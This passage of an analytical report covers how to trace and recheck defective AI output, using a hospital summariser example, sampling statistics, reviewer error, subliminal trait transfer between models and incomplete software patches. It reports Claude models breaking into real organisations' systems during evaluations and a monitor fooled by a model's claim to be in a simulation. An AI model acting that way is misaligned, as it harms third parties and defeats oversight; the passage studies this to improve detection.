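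Nabla (2024) replied that storing full recordings by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Doctors could store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. As safeguards, the company said it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio and that it split each finished note into individual facts, which a language model checked against the transcript and the patient's context.

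The privacy argument is reasonable, since a recording of a medical visit is highly sensitive. But the automatic check has the same weakness as a log that stores only the shortened note. If Whisper adds an invented sentence to the transcript, a fact taken from that sentence will match the transcript, and only a contradiction elsewhere in the patient's context might expose it. The doctor's review is a better safeguard because it happens soon after the visit, while the doctor still remembers what the patient said. That memory won't help someone who investigates six months later. Nabla also wrote that nobody had reported invented text as a significant issue in nine million visits. This is weak evidence, because a doctor who missed an invention at the time would have had no recording to check afterwards.

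The default appears to be unchanged. According to Nabla's help pages in June 2026, it doesn't store audio by default (Nabla's *HIPAA*), and it deletes each visit's data after 14 days and can't retrieve it (Nabla's *Storage Policy*), although customers can configure the period. Doctors export their notes to the hospital's own records before then, so the notes remain after the material needed to check them is gone.

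Other products keep material for longer. Microsoft retains audio and transcripts from Dragon Copilot, its clinical assistant, for up to 90 days. The University of Manchester's *Copilot chats and Teams meeting recaps to expire after 30 days* (2026) announced that the university would delete staff and student conversations with Microsoft's Copilot after 30 days, as part of its policy on efficient data handling. If the hospital in the example had kept its inputs for 14 days, by 20 April it would have lost those from about the first five weeks of its 51-day window. With a 30-day limit, it would have lost the first 20 days. A 90-day limit would have preserved everything until 30 May, which is enough only because the pharmacist was quick. The retention period has to be longer than defects usually take to come to light, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is a more realistic starting point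 than two weeks.

An organisation that can't keep every recording could keep a random sample, with consent, for a year or more. That would be enough to estimate how many notes were wrong, though not to identify each one.

### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

There is good evidence that people keep using a faulty source after its owner withdraws it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) tracked three image datasets for recognising faces or people. The creators of two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them in 2019 after critics objected to how the images were collected and how others were using them. In a 20% sample of the papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives, the researchers found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a post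 about the same research, reports at least 135 papers that used the DukeMTMC data after its removal.

Most of this use was through derivatives. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, including cropped or relabelled copies and six classes of pre-trained model. They consider their figures lower bounds, because they kept finding papers that used derivatives missing from their list and knew of no systematic way to find the rest. Without recorded links to follow, they had to carry out step 4 of the search procedure by reading papers.

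The creators had also never clearly told people to stop using the data. A clear statement might have helped, but it probably wouldn't have reached many users of derived models, since even licence restrictions were often dropped. MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but of 21 code repositories that offered models trained on it, 3 repeated that restriction and 18 released the models under commercial licences.

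LAION, a German non-profit, handled its withdrawal better. Its LAION-5B dataset, which developers had used to train image generators, contained more than 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. On 19 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some links led to child sexual abuse material. It had found more than 3,000 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024), and validated 1,008. LAION took down the dataset and every derivative it knew of and could reach, and urged everyone else to delete or clean their copies.

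In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset. Staff compared hashes of the images and links with about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, and with a list from Stanford (LAION, 2024). They removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but it is an upper bound only for material that those organisations already knew about. Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has reported, so the number doesn't measure how much abuse material the dataset originally contained.

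LAION told holders of old copies of its dataset to compare them with the new version and delete whatever was missing from it, because a published list of the bad links would have been a directory of abuse material. The main research version also leaves out about 65 million entries that looked unsafe on other grounds, which hides the 2,236 bad links among them. Holders therefore delete roughly 29,000 other entries for each bad one, which matters little in a dataset of this size. A company that has to warn customers about leaked passwords or private medical records in a training set could use the same method.

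The comparison cleans a dataset but does not fix models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the cleaned dataset but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn as well, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of them, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, remained easily accessible until the company Runway ML removed it that same week, eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset.

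### Defects that pass from model to model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass defects from one model to another. OpenAI rewarded one model for playful language, and some of its outputs became training examples. The training data for GPT-5.5 turned out to contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause. They had to add an instruction to the prompt of Codex, the company's coding tool, to suppress mentions of these creatures. A search limited to finished products will miss a successor that is still in training.

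Filtering is a sensible remedy when the defect is visible in the data, but a model can also pass on traits that aren't visible there. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images, with stronger transfer when the student trains on more of the teacher's data.

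The effect depends heavily on the base models and the training method. It is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, and only weak transfer has appeared between different ones. Many developers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, because this takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning removed the effect and that very small and very large adapters both weakened it. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of adapters.

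Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the trait most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest adapter did so 87% of the time. Full fine-tuning did transfer the trait when the student received far more data, so it doesn't guarantee protection. This study is more convincing than the first on adapter size because of the tuning, but in both studies ordinary amounts of data had little effect under full fine-tuning.

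A content filter can work as designed and still fail to stop a defect from spreading. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a language model told which preference to look for removes every suspicious answer. The student still acquires the preference. Later work found faint traces in these answers that human readers and language models could often identify, so a better filter might catch more of them. Number sequences give a filter much less to detect. Nief and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers eliminated the effect by ignoring, during training, the few positions where teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. But that requires access to the teacher, which a developer who bought or downloaded the data may not have.

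If a defective model wrote some of the training data and the defect lies in its weights, a safer rule is to remove everything that model wrote, including the parts that look harmless. The developer can do this only if the records show which model wrote each example. Alternatively, the developer can train the student from a different base model, which should considerably weaken the transfer of the defect.

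Developers also need to test the student, but a careless test can miss the trait. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the teacher preferred wolves and the student was trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The figure was 13.0% with no prompt and 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen, its real name, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students failed a one-word question about their favourite animal but mentioned the animal in everyday conversation. Developers should therefore test under the prompts used in both training and practice, and ask both open and direct questions.

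Most of the results above concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* also reports that aspects of a teacher's wording can pass to the student, which is closer to a habit of dropping negations. Even so, the hospital's smaller model is probably an easier case. Version 4.2 never had a tendency to drop "not", because an earlier step deleted the word before the model read the note. Its summaries of short notes should carry no trace of the defect, and anyone who has the original long notes can see which of their summaries are wrong. If the software team kept the 400 pairs, it can delete those that came from suspect notes, retrain the model and test it on notes full of negations.

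## How much accepted output to check again

After tracing what the defect affected, the hospital has to decide how much of it to read again. If comparing a summary with its note takes five minutes, rereading all 20,000 would take one pharmacist about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. Rereading only the 5,000 suspect summaries would take about 420 hours. Rereading a random sample would take even less time and can show roughly how many summaries are wrong, but it leaves most of the wrong ones in patients' records. The hospital will probably need to reread every summary in the dangerous groups and a sample of the rest.

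### Working back to the last good result

Clinical laboratories decide how many earlier results to recheck whenever a control fails. A control is a sample with a known value, used to check that an instrument measures correctly. Bachmann and Vandepoele explain in *The 7 best practices to recover from an out of control event* that if a laboratory runs controls every 12 hours and one fails, the fault could have started at any time since the last good one. Staff therefore repair the instrument and retest patient samples from that interval, which is the idea behind bracketing. If a new result differs from the old one by more than the allowable error, they issue a corrected report. If only the control material had gone bad, the patients' results stand.

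The size of the bracket depends on how often the laboratory runs controls. A laboratory that runs a control every 500 patient samples has ten times as many results to reconsider as one that runs a control every 50. MLO's *Resolving QC failures* adds that some samples may be too old to retest by the time a control fails. In a 2021 survey reported in *Internal quality control*, 54% of laboratories ran controls once a day, so a bracket can cover a full day's patients.

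The hospital had no controls for its summariser. If staff had given it a dozen long notes full of negations every week and compared the summaries with known correct ones, they would probably have caught the problem with version 4.2 within seven days. They would then have had about 2,700 summaries to reconsider instead of 20,000. They would also have needed a rule for what to do when a test failed. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* warns against just repeating a failed control on the same vial, because the second result is likely to fall within the limits anyway. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so a correct answer on the second try doesn't show that the failure was a fluke.

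American laboratory rules require staff to evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run, while the international standard ISO 15189 requires them to re-examine "relevant" samples. Neither rule fixes how many samples to retest. *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control* (Westgard, 2023) describes several shortcuts. In one, staff "walk back" through the run by retesting the last ten samples. If all ten agree with the original results, they stop; otherwise they retest the ten before those. Westgard calls ten a rule of thumb. Some laboratories don't look back at all. Surveyors quoted in Surveyor Newsletter's *Quality Review, Labs* (2024) cited one for failing to evaluate results back to the last acceptable control.

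Walking back works for an instrument that went wrong and stayed wrong, but it works badly for a fault that comes and goes. If 5% of the hospital's summaries were wrong, there would be a 60% chance that the last ten were all right (0.95¹⁰), and the search would then end at the first step. The hospital would do better to walk back through the summaries of the last ten long notes that contain a negation. If half of those summaries were wrong, the chance that all ten were right would be only about one in a thousand.

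Laboratories also save work by retesting only abnormal results, or only those close to a value at which the doctor would change the treatment. This is risky if the fault can make an abnormal result look normal, because staff would then skip the patients it harmed. Errors in the hospital's summaries can look normal too. "Patient should take ibuprofen" looks like an ordinary instruction, so the hospital should choose risk groups from the original notes and the patients' treatment, not from how suspicious the summaries look.

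### What a clean sample can show

Suppose staff draw 300 of the 20,000 summaries at random and find nothing wrong. There could still be wrong summaries among the other 19,700. If a share p of all summaries is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all right is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

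Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Their advice was for surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation. For the hospital's sample of 300 summaries, the limit is 3/300, or 1%, which is 200 summaries in the full set.

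That assumes reviewers notice every error they read. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the limit rises to 3/(d × n). With a detection rate of 80%, the limit is 1.25%, or 250 summaries.

Some calculators give a slightly higher limit. For a clean sample of 1,600, Grossman and Cormack's *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020) gives 0.23%, whereas the rule of three gives 0.19%. The higher figure comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance that the upper limit is too low, instead of 5%. Either is fine if the report states the method.

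The rule of three works when the sample is a small part of the whole. For larger samples, if k of N summaries are wrong, the chance of finding none of them is about (1 − d × n/N)ᵏ. The table shows how many of the 20,000 summaries staff would have to read for a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong one.

| Wrong summaries among 20,000 | Needed if reviewers catch every error | Needed if they catch 80% |
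|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 370 |
| 20 | 2,780 | 3,480 |
| 2 | 15,500 | 19,400 |
| 1 | 19,000 | Impossible with one reading |

The last row matters most for a hospital where a single wrong summary could kill someone. The hospital can't rule out one bad summary by sampling, or by reading every summary once if the reader misses one error in five.

The upper limit also isn't the best guess. The hospital knows that the defect exists, but the rule of three doesn't use that knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such knowledge in the estimate and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them to make decisions. Suppose the hospital expected one wrong summary in 100, based on tests of version 4.2, and gave that guess the same weight as 100 checked summaries. Adding 300 clean summaries would lower the estimate to one in 400,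 or about 50 wrong summaries in total.

At that rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would find one in every 500 summaries, which take 42 hours to read. The 1% limit would suggest one every 10 hours, which might lead the hospital to take pharmacists away from work that prevents more harm. More generally, a summary is worth rereading if p × d × H is greater than the cost of reading it, where H is the harm that a correction would still prevent. A summary about a blood thinner the patient takes every day is worth rereading at a much lower p than one about a finished course of vitamins.

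If the sample does contain errors, it gives only a rough estimate of the total. Three wrong summaries in 300 would suggest 200 in total, but the 95% range runs from roughly 40 to 580.

### Spending the checks where the risk is

A random sample of 300 from all 20,000 summaries would include only about 75 of the 5,000 suspect ones. If the signature from the trace is right and the other 15,000 summaries don't have this defect, reading the remaining 225 or so is mostly wasted effort. If all 300 were drawn from the suspects and none were wrong, the upper limit would be 50 wrong summaries instead of 200, for the same amount of reading.

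The hospital should first read the 400 suspect summaries about drugs that patients are still taking, which would take about 33 hours. A sample of the other 4,600 would probably contain errors, because the deletion step removed words from every one of these notes, and the hospital would then have to read the rest. It should also sample the 15,000 excluded summaries to test whether the signature missed anything.

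Random sampling is worst at finding rare, severe failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. If staff had read a random 10,000 instead, they would have missed all six about 64% of the time:

(1 − 10,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.64

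Finding no affected runs in a sample of 10,000 would have supported only the claim that fewer than about 42 runs were affected overall. Reviewers would have needed to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six affected runs, and nearly 140,000 for the same chance of finding all six. Four of the six attacked the same company. One of the other two published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and a sample of 10,000 had a 7% chance of including that run. When missing one case matters this much, investigators have to scan every record, usually with software, and how many cases they find depends on the scan's detection rate.

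### How much a scan misses

People tend to overestimate how much their searches find. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found about 20%. Reviewers who read the documents themselves do better, but in one study cited by Grossman and Cormack, such reviewers found 59% on average, with a range of 25% to 80%. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so a pharmacist looking for a missing "not" should do better, but 80% is still not an especially pessimistic assumption.

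Many scans have two stages: a quick filter picks out suspicious items, and a more careful reviewer reads them. Both stages must catch a defect for the scan to find it, so their detection rates multiply. If a filter catches 95% of defects and a reviewer catches 90% of those passed on, the scan finds 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). With three stages at 70% each, the scan finds 34%. The reviewer's rate should be measured on defects that the filter flagged. These may be easier to catch than average, so a rate measured on all defects could make the scan look worse than it is.

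Staff can test a scan by checking whether it finds cases they already know about. After discovering a fourth incident that its first review had missed, Anthropic ran a much wider scan, which found all four again and nothing else of similar severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A scan with detection rate d finds all four incidents with probability d⁴, which is 5% when d is about 0.47, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above about 47%. The evidence is weaker still if the designers built the scan around those four incidents, or if those four were the easiest to notice. To show with the same confidence that its detection rate is above 90%, a scan would have to find 29 out of 29 independent cases. To show that it is above 95%, it would have to find 59 out of 59.

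Most organisations don't have 59 known cases, so they have to plant some. The hospital could take correct summaries, delete a "not" from each, and mix them with the ones its reviewers are about to read. But the average detection rate can hide a class of errors that the reviewers never catch. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents that carried out clinical tasks. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of them but accepted all 38 cases in which the agent had deliberately skipped a laboratory check. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, a checker that followed the individual steps flagged nine. In those nine, the agent was right to order nothing, but it hadn't looked up the laboratory result that would have justified this.

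Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges, which are language models that assess other models' work, on errors in clinical notes. On false statements, the same judge scored 0.939 when researchers constructed the errors and 0.827 when doctors selected them. On omissions in real notes, both detections and false alarms rose steeply, so a threshold set on the test data would have been wrong in practice. The standard for an error mattered even more, because between 27.8% and 96.5% of notes contained something to report, depending on how strict it was. The hospital should therefore write down what counts as a wrong summary before anyone starts reading, and check a few detections by hand.

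Reviewers should test for omissions separately because an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that a doctor can compare an invented fact with its source, but has no similar way to notice that a tool left out a fact from a long medical history. The article is a perspective piece, and its authors say they know of no large study of the harm. In the hospital, a reviewer can catch "should take ibuprofen" by looking up ibuprofen in the note. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the reviewer has to read the whole note to find the omission.

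Once the hospital knows how often its reviewer errs, it can correct the count. Suppose an AI judge flags a share q of the summaries, catches a share d of the wrong ones and falsely flags a share f of the right ones. Then q = d × p + f × (1 − p), which gives:

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978) corrects the share of outputs a judge flags for its missed errors and false alarms. Suppose the judge flags 150 of the 5,000 suspect summaries, or 3%. If it catches 80% of wrong summaries and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones, the estimated number of wrong summaries is about 127, or 2.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that people who measure an AI judge's miss rate should use it to correct the reported quality, not just publish it alongside. The correction estimates the number of errors but doesn't identify which ones the judge missed.

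### Two reviewers and the errors they share

Without planted cases, the hospital can estimate what its reviewers missed by having two of them search the same summaries separately. Suppose a pharmacist finds 40 wrong summaries and a doctor finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The doctor found 20 of the pharmacist's 40, so the doctor's detection rate is about 50%. If the doctor's 30 are half of the total, there are about 60 wrong summaries. The two lists contain 50 different ones, so both reviewers missed about 10.

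Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimated total is N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the number found both times. With numbers this small, a rough 95% range for the total is 50 to 70, so anywhere from 0 to 20 may be left to find.

The estimate also assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, which they usually don't, because some errors are harder for everybody to find. If there were another 60 wrong summaries of a kind that neither the pharmacist nor the doctor would recognise, their lists would look the same, but 70 would remain unfound. The estimate of 10 is therefore better treated as a minimum.

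AI reviewers from the same model family are a bad choice for this method. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more alike when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when the models were more accurate. Switching to another company's model may not help much, at least among the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI judges chose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors at 7.7 times the rate expected by chance.

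The average correlation between those three judges' errors was 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of items, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of items. At a correlation of 0.56, they would coincide on about 4.8%, so adding the second judge would remove much less of the risk than it appears to. For larger groups, Hossain and colleagues convert n judges with an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

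n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main group of ten judges, made from five smaller models that each worked under two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. These judges chose the better answer, whereas the hospital needs to find a missing word, so the exact figures may not apply there. But different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of AI judge, and that using one after the other gained little.

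Mixing stronger and weaker models helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

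An AI judge may be better paired with a method that doesn't use a language model. In the study of clinical agents, a rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted faults and a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent (1 − 0.29 × 0.13). The hospital could easily copy this combination with a short program that counts the negations in each medication instruction and compares the note with the summary.

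### Checking what the search threw away

Lawyers have a well-developed method for testing a search that discards most of its material. In American civil cases, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions. Software often picks out the documents likely to be relevant, and people read only those. To find out what they have missed, lawyers sample the discarded documents.

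A low error rate in the discarded pile proves little by itself. In Grossman and Cormack's example, only 1% of the documents in a collection are relevant, so a review that finds none of them still leaves a discarded pile that is only 1% relevant. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* adds that lawyers who sample only this pile can overestimate their detection rate, because they ignore documents that human reviewers read and wrongly rejected.

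Gilbert's (2018) court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* avoids both problems. A side that uses software must sample 500 documents that the review marked as relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. An expert then judges all 3,000. The table shows this method applied to the hospital, with invented results. The hospital's reviewers have read the 5,000 suspects and marked 200 as wrong, while the signature excluded the other 15,000.

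| Pile | Size | Sample | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 200 | 100 | 90 | 180 |
| Read and cleared | 4,800 | 500 | 5 | 48 |
| Excluded by the signature | 15,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 15 |

The search found 180 of an estimated 243 wrong summaries, a detection rate of 74%. If the hospital had sampled only the excluded pile, it would have estimated 195 wrong summaries and a detection rate of 92%. The estimate of 15 missed errors in that pile is uncertain because it comes from only two summaries, and its 95% range is about 2 to 54. The hospital should still look at those two closely, because if both notes contain "nor", the signature is too narrow, and staff need to widen it and rerun the filter.

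Under the order, a detection rate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but not conclusive. The hospital shouldn't adopt that standard, because a document that lawyers miss is often similar to one they found, whereas each of the 63 missing summaries could affect a different patient. The standard doesn't have much independent support either, because Grossman also signed the order as the court's special master.

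The order assumes that the collection was complete, which no sample drawn from it can test. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident because the incident was in a set of transcripts that the review had never included.

### Rechecking without anchoring

A doctor has already signed every summary that the hospital wants to recheck. A reviewer who sees the signature may start by assuming the summary is right and look only for reasons to change that view, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Grossman and Cormack cite several experiments in which what reviewers knew about a document's origin, or even the order they saw the documents in, influenced their judgment.

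In the chicken case, Gilbert required the three samples to go to the expert as one mixed set, without showing which pile a document came from or how anyone had judged it. The order allows the expert to be someone who worked on the original review. The hospital should be stricter and use a pharmacist who signed none of the summaries. It should remove the signatures and mix in some planted errors, which also keep the reviewer alert when nearly everything is correct. The pharmacist could read the original note and write down the medication instructions before opening the summary.

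AI reviewers need similar protection from the explanations of the model they are checking. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the run that published the malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model hadn't noticed and described the harm it had caused. The safest approach is to run the reviewer twice, with and without the model's reasoning, and investigate anything that either pass flags.

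### When to stop

The hospital should write its stopping rule before the review starts, since tired reviewers with a growing backlog will find reasons to stop early. The court order in the chicken case is a reasonable model. Under that order, the lawyers continue the review and repeat the sampling as needed if the rejected and excluded piles still contain a substantial number of relevant documents that are neither trivial nor duplicates.

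Repeated sampling makes a false pass more likely. If 1% of the summaries are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors about 5% of the time. A hospital that draws a new 300 after every failure, and corrects only the few errors it finds, has a 22% chance of at least one clean sample in five attempts, and could then stop with nearly all the errors still in place. Staff should draw a new sample only after they have fixed the reason for the failure, for example by widening the signature and reading everything it adds. They should also choose a sample size that allows for more than one attempt. To keep the combined chance of a false pass at 5% over two attempts, each sample needs about 370 summaries instead of 300.

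A workable rule would be for the hospital to have two different reviewers read every suspect summary about a current drug, then have one reviewer read each of the other suspect summaries. The hospital would stop when reviewers find no wrong summaries in a fresh blind sample of everything cleared or excluded. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and the hospital accepts an upper limit of 20 wrong summaries, the sample has to contain about 3,500 summaries, which would take about 290 hours to read.

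## How often the first repair is incomplete: patch records and recurring accidents

Rechecking the hospital's old summaries won't help much if the vendor's repair is incomplete and the next version keeps making similar mistakes. Removing "not" from the list of deleted words would have prevented the error that the pharmacist caught, but "no" and "off" might still be on the list.

Software engineers have the best records of how often a first repair is incomplete, because their version-control systems store each repair and any later change to it. Studies have found that between 3% and 33% of first repairs needed more work. The figures vary mostly because the researchers counted different things.

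### What the patch records count

A patch, a code change meant to repair a fault, can leave part of the fault in place or introduce a new one. Yin, Yuan and colleagues looked for both kinds of failure in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011). They found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous events, the figure was 39%. Bugs that survive testing before release are probably harder to fix than average, which would raise these rates, but the researchers could count only the bad fixes that somebody had noticed, which would lower them.

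In *An empirical study of supplementary bug fixes*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2012) searched the histories of three open-source projects (two parts of the Eclipse programming tool, and Mozilla) for bugs whose identifying number appeared in more than one change to the code. Between 22% and 33% of bugs did. This overstates how often the first fix failed, because a second change may only tidy the code or copy a good fix to an older version.

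Each security flaw in the public catalogue has a CVE number, and a US government database links many of these entries to their patches. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, found 25,113 CVEs with patches to open-source software and read all 1,646 that had more than one patch. In 641 of these the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug. The incomplete fixes are 2.6% of the 25,113 CVEs, but the true share is almost certainly higher, because the researchers didn't check whether the single patches for the other 23,467 had worked.

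Many failed patches would look like successes in that database. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 failed security fixes in the Linux kernel, covering 52 CVEs. The original flaw and the flaw left by its patch typically had separate CVE numbers, so the database would show two flaws with one patch each.

Liu and colleagues also cite a figure of 12% from earlier work on open-source security fixes. The earlier researchers searched project histories for later changes that mentioned the same CVE or the original patch, which raised the share of CVEs with several changes from 11.5% to 22%. They set aside 242 CVEs whose changes all came within 24 hours, assuming that developers had delivered the fix in pieces, and read 50 of the other 440. The first patch was incomplete in 26 of these and introduced a new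 error in 17, and 4 had both problems. Scaled up to all security fixes, about 7% were incomplete and 5% harmful. The 12% appears to be the sum of these two rates, which counts the overlap twice. The share with either problem is closer to 11%.

Excluding the quick follow-ups probably made that estimate too low. Qi and colleagues give the time between first and last patch for 518 of their incomplete fixes, and it was less than a day for 336 of them (65%). But a gap of a few hours does much less harm than a long one. In the sample of 50, the typical incomplete fix was corrected after about six months. The two studies differ so much on timing partly because entries in the government database often go without updates after publication, so the database is more likely to contain corrections that came quickly.

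A reasonable estimate is therefore that about one in ten security patches, perhaps more, needs another repair. For fixes to ordinary bugs in large systems, the rate may be one in five. Neither number is a reliable estimate of an AI company's own failure rate, because retraining a model or rewriting a prompt is a different kind of repair.

### Attacks that reuse old flaws

Google tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected by mid-June 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four were variants of zero-days from the year before. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) puts the full-year count at 17 of 41 (41%), compared with 25% in 2020.

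These figures are shares of successful attacks, so they don't mean that 40% or 50% of patches fail. Attackers also have a good reason to study old patches for hints, which could raise the shares. Suppose vendors released 5,000 patches and 17 of them each left a variant that someone later exploited. Only 0.3% of the patches would have failed in this way, but those 17 variants could make up 41% of the year's zero-days.

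The trend is also hard to interpret. Google suggests that attackers may be exploiting more variants or vendors may be fixing flaws less thoroughly, but also that defenders may have become better at recognising variants or catching the attacks that use them. Some attacks are never counted because nobody detects them. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, including 14 in routers, security appliances and similar devices at the edge of a network. They think 14 is too low because most such devices can't run the software that detects attacks.

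| Source | Share | Likely error as a failure rate for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 14.8–24.4% of sampled fixes incorrect | Too low for these bugs, which may be harder than average |
| Park and colleagues | 22–33% of bugs had several changes | Too high, because it includes harmless changes |
| Earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues | About 11% of security fixes incomplete or harmful | Too low |
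| Qi and colleagues | 2.6% of security fixes incomplete | Much too low |
| Stone; Google | 9 of 18 and 17 of 41 zero-days were variants | Not a failure rate |

### Why the first patch falls short

Google considers a patch complete only if it is correct, meaning nobody can still exploit the flaw, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every place where the flaw occurs. Many vendors block only the route the reported attack took. Stone gives two examples, one in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, where attackers reached the same flaw by a different route. In an Apple driver, the repair checked that a size wasn't too large but didn't check whether it was too small.

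The 26 cases that Liu and colleagues collected show three kinds of mistake. Some developers repaired the symptom of a crash without understanding its cause. Others understood the cause but overlooked similar code. For example, one developer repaired several of Linux's file systems but left out tmpfs. The rest made a new mistake in the repair. In one case from 2005, a developer cleared the same piece of memory twice instead of clearing two pieces, and nobody corrected it for 1,564 days. The researchers found the cases by searching for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so they can't say how common each mistake is.

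Searching for code that resembles the code just repaired can reveal incomplete fixes, but similarity is a limited guide. Liu and colleagues built a tool to do this, ran it on 1,615 Linux CVEs and found two previously unknown incomplete fixes. Park and colleagues found that only a small portion of follow-up fixes resembled the original fix. Connections between files were a better clue. About two thirds of the files that developers changed only in the follow-up had a direct link to the place they had first repaired, for example because one called a function in the other. For the hospital, that would mean checking whatever feeds text into the deletion step or uses its output, as well as looking for other word lists.

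Faulty fixes come from senior developers as well as from people new to the code. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of incorrect fixes came from people who had never worked on the files involved. Qi and colleagues found that when a security patch introduced a new vulnerability, the person who submitted it was almost always a founder or another senior contributor. This doesn't show that senior people make more mistakes, since they may also submit most of the patches, but it suggests that their work needs review too.

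A failed repair can be worse than a known fault because people stop being careful. Woo (2025) warns that developers may believe software is safe when a flaw has been only partly repaired. Automatic checks aren't yet a dependable safeguard. Qi and colleagues tested whether seven vulnerability detection methods could identify first patches that would need another, and concluded that developers needed more effective methods.

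### Repairs written by AI agents

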